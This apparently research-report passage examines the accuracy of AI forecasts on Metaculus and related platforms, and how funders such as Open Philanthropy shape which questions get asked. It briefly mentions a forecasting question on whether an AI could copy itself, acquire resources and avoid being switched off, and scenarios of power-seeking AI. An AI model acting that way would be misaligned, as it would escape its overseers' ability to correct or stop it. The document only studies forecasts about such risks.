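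Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in Metaculus data. Of 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions, 35 had deadlines still in the future. Including them raised the rate at which events happened, for any given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed removes the bias, and Metaculus does this in its public track record. Anyone who makes their own list of resolved AI questions could easily forget this step, and AI would then appear to be moving faster than people had predicted.

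Metaculus also adjusts individual scores when a question resolves early. It averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life and counts every day after the resolution as zero. Without this rule, people could gain by forecasting a Moon landing at close to 100% at first, when the question could only resolve yes, and lowering the number later. Lehmann points out that even with the rule, impatient forecasters may put too much probability on early dates, because those dates could earn them points soon.

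### The record on AI questions

Dillon's July 2021 study, which supplied the baseline count of AI questions, was also the first careful look at the forecasts' accuracy. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of 41 questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. He distrusted this result for the reason Lehmann later set out, so he checked the unresolved questions too. Forecasters had given five of the 41 questions at least a 75% chance each of resolving by then, but only two of those five had.

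The yes-or-no questions gave a similar result. Dillon added up the forecasts for 41 possible developments, which implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a total that low would have had about a 2.5% chance, but he doubted that they were, since a slow year for AI would affect many at once. On the 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast in half the cases and slower in the other half. However, only two results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have. Dillon called the evidence of a bias towards expecting fast progress weak. The evidence that forecasters were too sure of their numbers looks stronger.

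In 2023 there was a dispute over the accuracy of Metaculus's AI forecasts. Forecasting 50% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. Using figures from Metaculus's track record page, Grilo reported a score of 0.237 for AI questions, against 0.126 for all questions, and described the AI forecasts as close to random.

Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions, and that the score across all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions was 0.207. It added that even perfect forecasters get poor Brier scores on uncertain questions. If an event's true probability is p, the best possible expected score is p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. An aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters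 with good records scored 0.182.

The case was clearer on 88 numerical questions. On a measure similar to the Brier score, Metaculus calculated 0.096 for the community and 0.172 for a flat forecast. A commenter asked for the data and analysis so others could check them, since Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest. Peter Mühlbacher, who wrote the analysis with two others, pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share his code.

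Metaculus was right that 0.207 is better than a coin flip, but a coin flip is easy to beat because most of the developments that AI questions cover don't happen by the deadline. In Dillon's sample, 27% of the developments happened, and a forecaster who gave every one a 27% chance would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203. Grilo made a similar comparison and got 0.232 for the constant forecast, against 0.237 for the community. The test is unfair to the community because nobody could have known those shares in advance, but it does suggest that on yes-or-no questions the community had only modest skill at telling which developments would happen.

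| Yes-or-no questions | Community's Brier score |
|---|---|
| 41 AI questions, 2021 (Dillon) | 0.203 |
| AI questions, early 2023 (Grilo) | 0.237 |
| 64 AI questions, 2023 (Metaculus) | 0.207 |
| All subjects, early 2023 (Grilo) | 0.126 |

A few months after this exchange, Open Philanthropy published its analysis of the tournament it had commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto looked at where each result fell in the forecast distribution. A result at the 50th percentile matches the median forecast, and one at the 90th is far above it. If forecasters have no bias, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

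Prieto found no evidence of bias in the forecasts overall, but within categories, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by too little to rule out chance. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

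The tournament's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. A flat forecast scores zero, and about 70% of the tournament's forecasts did better. Prieto thought the questions might have been harder than usual, or that forecasters might have put in less effort despite the prizes. Scores were no better on questions that had more forecasters or resolved sooner. Forecasters in the earlier private series scored 1.766 on its 11 resolved numerical questions, but those were different questions, so the higher score doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

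This result is historical, because most of the questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards. Prieto also warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his work.

### How the question mix changes the verdict

Prieto's overall result of no bias combines errors that ran in opposite directions, and the number of questions in each category affects how far they cancel out. An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that results on benchmark questions land on average at the 65th percentile of the forecasts, so progress is faster than expected, and results on hardware questions land at the 35th. If w is the share of benchmark questions, the average for the whole set is:

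65w + 35(1 − w) = 35 + 30w

| Benchmark questions | Hardware questions | Average percentile | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | Forecasters have no bias |
| 80% | 20% | 59 | AI is moving faster than forecasters expect |
| 20% | 80% | 41 | AI is moving slower than forecasters expect |

The forecasters are the same in every row, and Metaculus has computed every score correctly. A sponsor who paid mostly for benchmark questions would find that experts and crowds keep underestimating AI, and one who paid mostly for hardware questions would find that they keep overestimating it. This could happen without either sponsor intending it. In the real tournament, whoever chose the commissioned themes also helped determine the overall result.

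The mix of questions affects accuracy as well as bias. Grilo found that the average Brier scores of the site's categories ranged from about 0.04 at the 5th percentile to 0.30 at the 95th. A site could improve its average by publishing more questions in the easy categories.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) shows, by accident, how the choice of questions can change a score. On 568 yes-or-no questions about all subjects, resolved between 2019 and 2025, the community's Brier score was 0.084. To compare it with language models, Spiro also calculated the score without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The community's score worsened to 0.100, although its forecasts hadn't changed. The community must have averaged about 0.04 on the 154 excluded questions, so they were much easier than the rest.

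The score also depends on when the forecast is measured. Grilo's analysis reported a Brier score of 0.126, but a reader commented that the track record page showed 0.092. By default, the page scored the forecast at resolution, when the answer is often nearly obvious, while Grilo averaged over the whole time that each question was open. Both numbers are correct, so a funder could quote 0.092 in a grant announcement and a critic could quote 0.126 for the same forecasts.

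Researchers can partly correct for question difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adjusts the Brier score by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty and adding back the average difficulty. For example, a Brier score of 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25, where the average is 0.15, becomes 0.10. This makes it fairer to compare people who answered different questions. It doesn't show whether the questions were worth asking, or how to handle errors on benchmarks and hardware that point in opposite directions. Reporting each category separately, as Prieto did, is more useful for that.

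### Whether the benchmark error has lasted

Evidence from outside the tournament suggests that Prieto's finding about benchmarks was not due to chance. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on how fast AI would improve on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasters had given little probability to results as high as those that occurred. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were among the best calibrated, while the forecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

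The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error among a different group. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants in the institute's 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, says the underestimate was worst among superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. A single score for technology as a whole would have combined the two errors.

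Forecasts made at the start of 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people run by AI Digest, a separate project. Epoch AI compares the survey's outlook to "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and serious dangers follow. About half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

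| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts were too high for coding and public concern, and much too low for revenue and cybersecurity. If its fears had made it exaggerate everything about AI, all of these forecasts would be expected to be too high. The revenue error was also in the opposite direction from the error in Open Philanthropy's tournament, where forecasters had been slightly too optimistic on economic questions. So nobody can work out a correction for each of Prieto's categories and apply it to the next set of questions.

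The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecast was 40%. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question was never resolved. OpenAI's ratings decided the three other risk questions, on cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, so those forecasts about the company were scored against its own judgements.

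## How funded questions direct the attention of forecasters, readers and funders

A sponsor can change what people on a forecasting site think about without making any score incorrect. Forecasters have limited time, and readers notice only a few of the available forecasts. When a sponsor's money draws both groups to one question, they have less time for other questions.

### What prize money buys

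Metaculus offers builders of forecasting bots $175,000 a year in prizes through FutureEval, its project for comparing AI systems with people. It set a $5,000 prize pool for the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest for people who forecast current events. Metaculus planned to hold three Cups a year. If each has the full pool, they offer a total of $15,000 a year, about a twelfth of the prize money for bot builders.

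A simple model shows how prizes could steer effort. Suppose two contests have prize pools P₁ and P₂, and forecasters care only about money and win in proportion to the hours they put in. If h₁ and h₂ are the total hours everyone spends on each contest, an hour earns P₁/h₁ in one and P₂/h₂ in the other. Forecasters will move to whichever pays better until the two are equal:

P₁/h₁ = P₂/h₂, so h₁/h₂ = P₁/P₂

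If forecasters divided their hours in proportion to the money offered, a sponsor who put $30,000 on questions about AI hardware would get three times as many hours as one who put $10,000 on questions about AI and wages.

Most Metaculus users aren't like the forecasters in this model, because they compete for reputation or forecast for fun. Lifland remembered the commissioned AI tournament as short of forecasters even though it offered prizes. The two AGI questions are popular, though Metaculus couldn't pay an accuracy prize on either until it resolves. An interesting question with no prize probably attracts more forecasters than a dull one with a small prize.

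Prizes should matter more for work that few people would do as a hobby, such as building a bot and keeping it running for months, so FutureEval's prize money draws programmers into automated forecasting. It does little to draw anyone to AI as a subject, because most of the bots' questions come from the site's ordinary feed.

The results of a bot tournament are news about AI even when the questions are about elections or flu. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that AI systems could overtake its community by April and its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027, and it recommended the forecasting benchmark to policymakers and journalists. Open Philanthropy paid for the early bot tournaments out of its AI-risk budget to learn what language models can do. Judging the sponsor's influence by the subjects of the questions would miss this attention to AI.

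The Cup also has prizes for the ten best comments, and one person can win up to $750. A well-reasoned comment can win even if its forecast turns out to be wrong. This is sensible because readers learn more from an argument than from a percentage alone. But Metaculus chooses the winning comments by judgement, so a proper scoring rule determines only part of the prize money. A sponsor who paid for comment prizes in an AI tournament would be paying for arguments about AI that are not scored against outcomes.

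Questions that have neither funding nor a popular subject can get very few forecasts. One Metaculus user, commenting under *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, said he had posted questions he wanted answered, but so few people forecast on them that the results seldom changed his mind. He thought he would learn something useful if someone paid for more forecasts. Replying to a similar point, an economist who works on a prediction platform for social science said that even five forecasts give much of the benefit of a crowd. Another commenter doubted that this holds for technical questions on Metaculus, where forecasters may know little about the subject. If the economist is right, a question with 28 forecasters can still get a good answer, and its main disadvantage is that few people see it.

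### Who uses the published forecasts

Journalists who cover Metaculus's AI forecasts tend to focus on AGI. The Decoder and TechBullion both reported medians from the AGI questions, which they could find without a sponsor's tournament. The 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned seem to have received no comparable press coverage. A count of machine learning papers is not very newsworthy, so the questions most clearly linked to a sponsor may have had the least effect on the public.

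Officials using Metaculus's AI forecasts are harder to find. The site's best-documented official user is the Virginia Department of Health, which used it to plan for disease. Officials have more visible links with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in the same discussion that the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports by the research organisation RAND all cite FRI's work. He also listed citations in the New York Times, the Economist and Bloomberg, and presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science ministry. He added that FRI couldn't publish many details of its effect on decisions, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust.

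Rosenberg also argued that forecasts of AI timelines and risk have greatly affected people's careers. One of his examples is 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, which bases some of its advice on such forecasts. If he is right, a forecast can influence the next generation of AI researchers even if no official reads it. Another commenter said that forecasting AGI timelines had changed the priorities of AI safety work, but allowed that particular reports and expert opinions might have mattered more than prediction markets.

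### How forecasts helped lead to a grant for Metaculus

Open Philanthropy has used forecasts to decide what to fund, and some of the resulting money went back into forecasting. Rosenberg says FRI heard that its 2022 tournament on existential risk had partly inspired the funder's call for better AI benchmarks.

The text of the call, which Open Philanthropy launched in November 2023, supports him. Open Philanthropy cited the tournament to show that debate and existing evidence weren't producing agreement about AI. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a median estimate of 7.5% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least concerned third. Yet both groups expected the best AI in 2030 to score about 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tests whose results would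 change minds.

It also cited a question from FRI's follow-up study that did divide the two sides. FRI asked whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The concerned group's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%.

This call also funded the Metaculus tournaments that compare language models with people, according to Open Philanthropy's award notice. The call funded at least two other forecasting projects.

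| Recipient | Amount | Project |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | $606,600 | Benchmark of how well language models forecast geopolitical events |
| Metaculus | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |
| FRI | $100,000 | Forecasting benchmark for language models, with Jacob Steinhardt's lab |

Of the three awards, FutureSearch's was the largest and FRI's the smallest. Together they come to about $1.24 million, or 5% of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy had granted through the call by the time it closed in July 2024. FRI helped to inspire the call and later received money from it. Open Philanthropy also thanked Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, in the call's acknowledgements for comments on a draft. Research funders often consult people they may later fund, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had consulted Karger, but the overlap shows how few people take part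 in these decisions.

The loop is weaker for Metaculus than for FRI, because the forecasts the call cites came from FRI. Metaculus's results may still have influenced the call. Javier Prieto helped develop it, and four months before its launch he had published his finding that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. The call doesn't credit that finding.

The call also didn't pay anyone to ask questions about AI. It excluded expert surveys and forecasts of AI's wider effects, and listed FRI's tournament as an example of what wouldn't qualify. Metaculus received the money to test language models. Open Philanthropy funded studies of AI's wider effects through a separate, smaller call, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, which closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants. One of those grants paid for an expert panel, presumably LEAP, to forecast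 AI's capabilities and economic impacts.

A benchmark that Coefficient Giving funded to test AI also became the subject of a forecasting question. It funded Cybench through its 2023 benchmark call, and AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked forecasters to predict the top score on it. In a 2025 call for better evaluations, issued under its old name, Coefficient Giving cited Cybench as an example of a benchmark it had funded that government institutes had then used to test new models.

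Funding benchmarks may have a more lasting influence than any tournament. Forecasting platforms want questions with clear answers, and a published benchmark supplies them with almost no extra work, so whoever pays for benchmarks partly determines which AI questions are easy to ask. The 2023 call ruled out benchmarks of fairness, ethics and values. Someone who wanted a forecast about hacking could use Cybench, but would have to find or build a test before asking how fairly AI systems will treat benefit claimants.

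### What research on news and health says about agenda-setting

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw conducted the best-known study of agenda-setting during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and compared the answers with the coverage in the news media those voters used. The voters largely named the issues that received the most coverage. McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972 as evidence that news media can change what people think about, even without changing their opinions.

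*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how later research moved from studying which issues seem important to studying which features of an issue or candidate seem important. A forecasting platform that publishes many questions about AI makes AI more prominent as an issue. If most of those questions are about when machines will match people, that date also becomes the prominent feature of AI, and readers may think less about wages or who owns the systems.

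A match between the issues editors cover and the issues voters care about doesn't show which influenced the other, because editors may cover what voters already care about. The same problem applies to Metaculus, whose users were interested in AGI before the large grants.

Health research gives more direct evidence of sponsors' influence. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of researchers who took money from the alcohol industry early in their careers, cites a 2018 review by Fabbri and colleagues for the claim that industry money can move whole fields towards topics that suit companies. In a separate study, described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, Fabbri's team examined projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of problems such as obesity and diabetes, and only 10% concerned highly processed food.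 Even if all the exercise studies were accurate, people who read the whole set would have learned a lot about exercise and little about the sponsors' products.

Health researchers also distinguish a sponsor's influence on topics from biased results. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes a "funding effect", in which sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, and treats a shift in research topics as a further problem. Scoring forecasts protects Metaculus against most of the funding effect but not against a shift in question topics.

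*Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports that some studies found that links with industry skew academic agendas, while others found no significant skew. It criticises both sets of studies for relying on case studies, surveys and interviews, since researchers may not notice what influences their choices. Asking Metaculus's staff whether the grants affected their questions would have the same weakness.

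The comparison with health research is strongest in showing that a sponsor can influence a field by choosing its topics, even when each result is sound. It is weaker on motive, because a food company loses sales if researchers blame its products, while Open Philanthropy sells nothing. Open Philanthropy would gain from learning that its fears were exaggerated, since it could then spend the money elsewhere. The closest equivalent of a food company would be an AI developer that paid for a tournament on the medical benefits of AI.

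Adding a forecasting question is also easier than adding a research project. A scientist who spends five years studying exercise can't spend them studying processed food, but a Metaculus user can post a question about wages in an afternoon, and others can answer it in minutes. But health research has public funders who can pay for topics that companies avoid. Nearly all of Metaculus's recorded grants came from people who share a concern about catastrophic risk, so it is less clear who would pay for the topics they neglect.

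### The 2026 dispute over forecasting grants

In 2026, soon after Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on it and thought this should have produced visible results by now. As examples of such results from other causes, he gave hens freed from cages, lives saved from malaria and laws on AI. He suspected that forecasting kept its funding because it had become part of the movement's culture and was fun, like a board game that players could mistake for useful work.

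Some of his claims about money were wrong or out of date. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group he had listed as receiving millions, replied that most of its income came from clients, and he agreed to correct the post. He also wrote that Metaculus continues to receive millions of dollars a year, but no platform grant of that size is on record after April 2024. Still, a commenter put the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025 at $15.9 million.

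Rosenberg agreed with many of the criticisms and defended FRI mainly with examples about AI. One reader responded that the defence would be mostly empty without them. The reader concluded that FRI's kind of forecasting might be better thought of as a branch of AI safety, and that it would then face the harder test of competing with everything else in the AI safety budget.

Rosenberg largely accepted this. He said that most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to research on automating forecasting, and that it seemed right to compare FRI with other AI projects. He proposed "AI measurement" as a funding category alongside AI governance and technical safety research. His answer explains why an AI-risk fund might support FRI, but it also confirms that a leading forecasting organisation now works largely on AI.

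Another commenter asked whether forecasting is useful only for AI, or is also useful elsewhere but has attracted more interest in AI. The commenter wondered how much time leaders of other charities spend thinking about which forecasts they need, and which forecasting organisation they would even contact. Forecasting may suit AI unusually well if those leaders have tried hard to think of useful forecasts and found none, but if nobody has tried, the emphasis on AI partly reflects which groups have requested forecasts.

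The available figures don't show whether sponsors have captured forecasting. One participant guessed that less than $2 million a year goes to forecasting for animal welfare, and perhaps $10 million to forecasting for AI and other long-term causes, a category he stretched to include METR. That five-to-one ratio would suggest capture only if donors' total budgets for the two areas were similar. If donors spend five times as much on AI and long-term causes as on animals, forecasting gets the same share of both budgets.

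An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security. He later wrote in a comment that almost everyone he spoke to valued the work that goes into forecasts, such as writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open, and regarded accurate forecasts as a side effect. If they are right, the questions are the main product of forecasting, and who chooses them matters more than how the answers are scored.

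### Who makes the charge against sponsors

None of these people accused a sponsor of tilting Metaculus's AI questions. Abramovitch complained that the forecasts are of little use, which would be equally true if the questions were balanced. In another discussion, Abramovitch, who works at the AI company Mechanize, objected to AI safety people's power over grants, saying that they shouldn't decide things for other causes and already had "more than enough power" in the movement.

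The closest charge by a well-known critic appears in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote that Open Philanthropy had bad AI timelines and bad estimates of the chance of ruin, and that these beliefs controlled funding, and he invited readers to prove him wrong. He doesn't appear to have had Metaculus in mind. Given his other views, he presumably thought the funder was too relaxed about AI, so on his account a platform that followed its beliefs would have made people worry too little.

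Nobody prominent seems to have published the full charge against Metaculus, so the argument has to be assembled from its parts:

1. A few like-minded funders supply most of the philanthropic money for forecasting.
2. The largest of them thinks that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. It can affect which questions a platform asks.
4. The choice of questions changes what people pay attention to.

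The conclusion is that a funder's worries about AI have drawn public attention to those worries, even if every forecast is honest.

Open Philanthropy accounts for about 91% of Metaculus's known philanthropic cash, so the concentration of funding is the easiest part of the argument to support. The best objection is that forecasting has other sources of money. The Swift Centre gets most of its money from client work, and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars from investors. But those markets need questions that people want to bet on, and Abramovitch describes their output as odds on basketball players and short-term Bitcoin prices. A question about a slow social effect of AI would be as hard to place there as one about a distant catastrophe.

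Open Philanthropy's view of AI risk is also public. Its benchmark call asked for tests of whether AI agents might soon kill thousands of people or cause other large-scale destruction, though the first item on its list was whether agents could replace people in professions that employ a large share of workers. A sponsor can worry about a risk and still want an honest answer. Open Philanthropy hoped that if AI agents did badly on the tests, people who feared an imminent catastrophe would become less worried, and it warned that strict regulation would be a huge overreach if language models turned out to be overhyped. FRI's forecasts, which Open Philanthropy helped to pay for, have often not supported its fears. Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts predict the kind of transformation that AI safety researchers discuss.

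There is good evidence that funders can affect the questions in commissioned sets, since the finished questions matched the themes in Open Philanthropy's notice of its contract with Hypermind. In that notice, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, Open Philanthropy explains that it doesn't usually publish pages for contractor agreements, so there may be other commissions that outsiders don't know about. Paying a contractor for particular forecasts is the most direct way for a funder to choose questions, and the least likely to appear in a public grant list.

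Sponsors have a strong defence that they may properly pay to learn what they need to know. Few people would object to a health department paying for forecasts of flu cases. A funder deciding how to spend millions on AI has as good a reason to buy forecasts about AI, and the forecasts remain on the site for others to use. Tereick said that the forecasting programme wanted accurate answers to questions that could influence decision-makers, in global health as well as catastrophic risk. Critics of AI companies who want forecasts about discrimination can also pay for them.

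This defence justifies each purchase, but it doesn't address how readers interpret the whole list. A health department's tournament carries the department's name, so readers can see why it asks about flu. A public platform's general list of AI questions looks more like a guide to what informed people consider important. If one sponsor's needs heavily shaped that list, readers could mistake its priorities for everybody's. Groups without money also can't practically respond by funding their own questions, and the groups most affected by automated decisions are often poor.

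The argument that a funder has moved attention towards catastrophe is incomplete, because it shows only that a funder can affect the questions. The commissioned questions did not cover catastrophe, and the best-known questions on AGI and catastrophe predate the large grants.

The effect on attention is the least certain part. McCombs and Shaw studied voters who relied on the news for most of what they knew about a campaign, whereas people who read Metaculus have often chosen it because they already follow AI. Decision-makers may not read the forecasts. The founder of a company that has supplied forecasting tools to more than 150 organisations wrote in the 2026 dispute that clients left because too few employees took part or because their leaders ignored the forecasts, never because the predictions were inaccurate. Sponsors' influence is probably strongest among forecasters, funders and young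 people choosing careers in AI, because these groups read the questions closely.

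## How other forecasting platforms handle sponsors

Every forecasting organisation needs funding, and its funders usually want to know about something in particular. Metaculus lets its partners pick the subject and writes the questions itself, while other organisations divide the work differently.

| Platform | Who pays | Who chooses questions | Who resolves them | What outsiders can see | What the payer gains from an answer |
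|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA contests and SciCast | US intelligence research agency | The agency; on SciCast, researchers and volunteers | The agency or its researchers | Aims and contractors | A test of forecasting methods |
| Good Judgment | Clients | Clients for private work, staff for the public site | Staff | Little about private work | Advice |
| Hypermind's AI questions | Open Philanthropy | Themes set in the contract | Probably Hypermind | Price and themes | Estimates of AI progress |
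| INFER and RAND | Mainly Open Philanthropy at first, later also RAND's own funds | Officials and RAND researchers, through staff | Staff | Funders, but rarely who asked | Material for policy research |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Largely Open Philanthropy | The institute | The institute | Grant sums and purposes | Evidence for grantmaking |
| Manifold | Investors, donors and users | Any user | Usually the question's creator | The creator's username | Depends on the user |
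| Kalshi and Polymarket | Traders and investors | The exchange | The exchange, or a vote of token holders | Contract rules and prices | Trading profits and fees |
| Metaculus | Donors and clients | Users, staff and partners | Staff | Partner labels, some under pseudonyms | Depends on the partner |

Open Philanthropy appears in three of the rows above Metaculus's, so similar AI questions on those platforms wouldn't show that Metaculus chose its questions independently of its funder. The intelligence agency and the exchanges are better comparisons because their money comes from elsewhere.

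### Government contests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting contest between research teams in 2011. IARPA asked the teams 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, IARPA's studies focused on how accurately crowds forecast geopolitical events, so it posed many questions in quick succession.

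A sponsor testing a method doesn't much care whether a particular answer is yes or no, but it needs many questions that resolve before the programme ends to learn whether the method works. IARPA therefore had a reason to prefer questions about the near future, although it had nothing to sell and no cause to promote.

SciCast applied the idea to science and technology. George Mason University launched the site in January 2014 with IARPA funding, and its users forecast hundreds of events. IARPA's page on *ForeST*, the programme behind SciCast, describes generating questions from indicators in scientific papers and patents, and having more than 10,000 scientists and engineers help write and resolve questions. Under that design, a question about machine learning could reach the site because more papers on it were appearing or because a volunteer proposed it, even if no one in an intelligence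 agency wanted the answer.

SciCast still needed its sponsor's money to ask any questions. It shut in 2015 after losing its main IARPA funding. Its organisers hoped to reopen it that autumn with a new sponsor from science and technology, but had not done so by January 2016.

### Work for clients

Good Judgment began as the winning team in the IARPA contest. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led it, and by the summer of 2013 it was the only team IARPA still funded. In 2015 it spun off a company that sells custom forecasts and training. The company also runs a free public site, Good Judgment Open, with questions on politics, finance, entertainment and sport.

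A client who orders a custom forecast openly chooses its subject. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters assigned probabilities to the premises of a report on power-seeking AI that Joe Carlsmith had written for Open Philanthropy. The questions followed the funder's thinking, since they were the steps of Carlsmith's argument, and the forecasters mostly judged his route to catastrophe rather than proposing others. They were still far less worried than he was.

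Hypermind's AI contract was a more ordinary purchase. Good Ventures dates it to March 2021, three months after Metaculus opened its side of the tournament. The Hypermind and Metaculus contracts together cost roughly $2,000 a question. Metaculus advertised a $50,000 prize pool. If that came out of its $100,000 contract, half of the contract money went to forecasters.

A sponsor that runs the same questions on two sites can learn whether the forecasts depend on which crowd makes them, but not whether the questions leave out a subject, because both crowds get the same list.

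The buyer and the assessor were also close colleagues. Open Philanthropy names Luke Muehlhauser as the staff member who investigated the Hypermind contract, and Prieto later thanked him for comments on the analysis of the Metaculus results. That analysis found that the forecasts had barely beaten chance, and Open Philanthropy published it anyway. A client who wanted to use the tournament to promote a view of AI would have had little reason to publish that finding.

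### INFER and RAND

One organization funded INFER, a forecasting site for American policymakers, while others supplied its questions. In September 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $7,993,780 to a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security. The grant was for two forecasting platforms that would help answer policymakers' questions, according to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. INFER opened in 2022 with a public site, and its founders hoped to add classified sites for government.

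RAND took over INFER in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That August, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $3.4 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* describes the money as a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and says he allocated it to the forecasting platform. Although the gift was formally discretionary, Open Philanthropy's forecasting team had recommended it, so people had probably discussed what it was for.

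The two awards total $11.4 million, close to the $11.9 million that Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus. The people involved also overlapped. INFER succeeded Foretell, a forecasting site at a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy had launched with a large grant. Matheny was the centre's first director and had earlier managed SciCast's parent programme at IARPA.

RAND discloses in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that RAND researchers and the policymakers they support sent in requests, which staff then broke into narrower questions. Its current example starts with how to position NATO forces in Poland, then narrows to how likely Russia is to invade a Baltic state, and then to how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the war in Ukraine. Staff word the questions to address an official's concern, much as they do for a sponsor's concern in a Metaculus partner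 tournament.

The RAND staff who turned clients' requests into questions also had sole discretion to decide the answers, so the clients did not decide them.

RAND could direct forecasters' effort more firmly than Metaculus does with prizes. It paid a stipend to 50 Pro Forecasters, who worked on monthly topics assigned according to stakeholders' priorities (RAND 2024). Users also had to explain their forecasts. They wrote 183,752 rationales for 200,901 forecasts over the platform's life, and RAND included rationales in frequent reports for government readers. A client who wanted to understand an issue could learn as much from the rationales as from the percentages.

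The AI questions reflected the concerns of people who work on national security. RAND researchers studying China's chip industry asked the crowd about lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. One of them, Ying Yi Dang, expected the forecasts to inform policy proposals for "U.S. leadership in AI". An unnamed government stakeholder asked about China's AI technology, as well as economic crises in Africa and South America and conflict in Syria. The AI questions focused on competition between countries and almost never on catastrophe, although much of the funding came from a funder worried about catastrophe.

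RAND's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) shows how such an interest affects a milestone. The question opened in September 2025 and asks for separate probabilities that an American and a non-American developer will train a model with at least 10²⁷ computing operations before June 2027. RAND's background text put the largest known model, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, one doubling short, and cited research in which training computation doubled about every six months. On that trend, the threshold was about half a year away and the deadline was 20 months away. For American companies, the uncertainty was mostly about whether growth would slow or companies would stop publishing figures. Whether a foreign developer could reach the threshold was harder to forecast and matters more for export controls.

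For this question, statements by the developers take precedence over estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. A company can therefore affect the result by announcing a number or by keeping quiet, as it can on Metaculus's AGI questions. RAND does not state on the question's page who requested the question.

The platform closed in 2026, before the question's deadline. RAND has archived 409 published questions, of which it scored 298. The other 111 have no score, perhaps because they were still open or because staff voided them. RAND gives no reason for the closure, but Open Philanthropy's gift was for two years from August 2024, and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had stopped operating in March 2026. If the money ran out, losing a sponsor created a problem that a scoring rule can't fix, because forecasters aren't accountable for their forecasts on distant questions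 when nobody remains to settle them.

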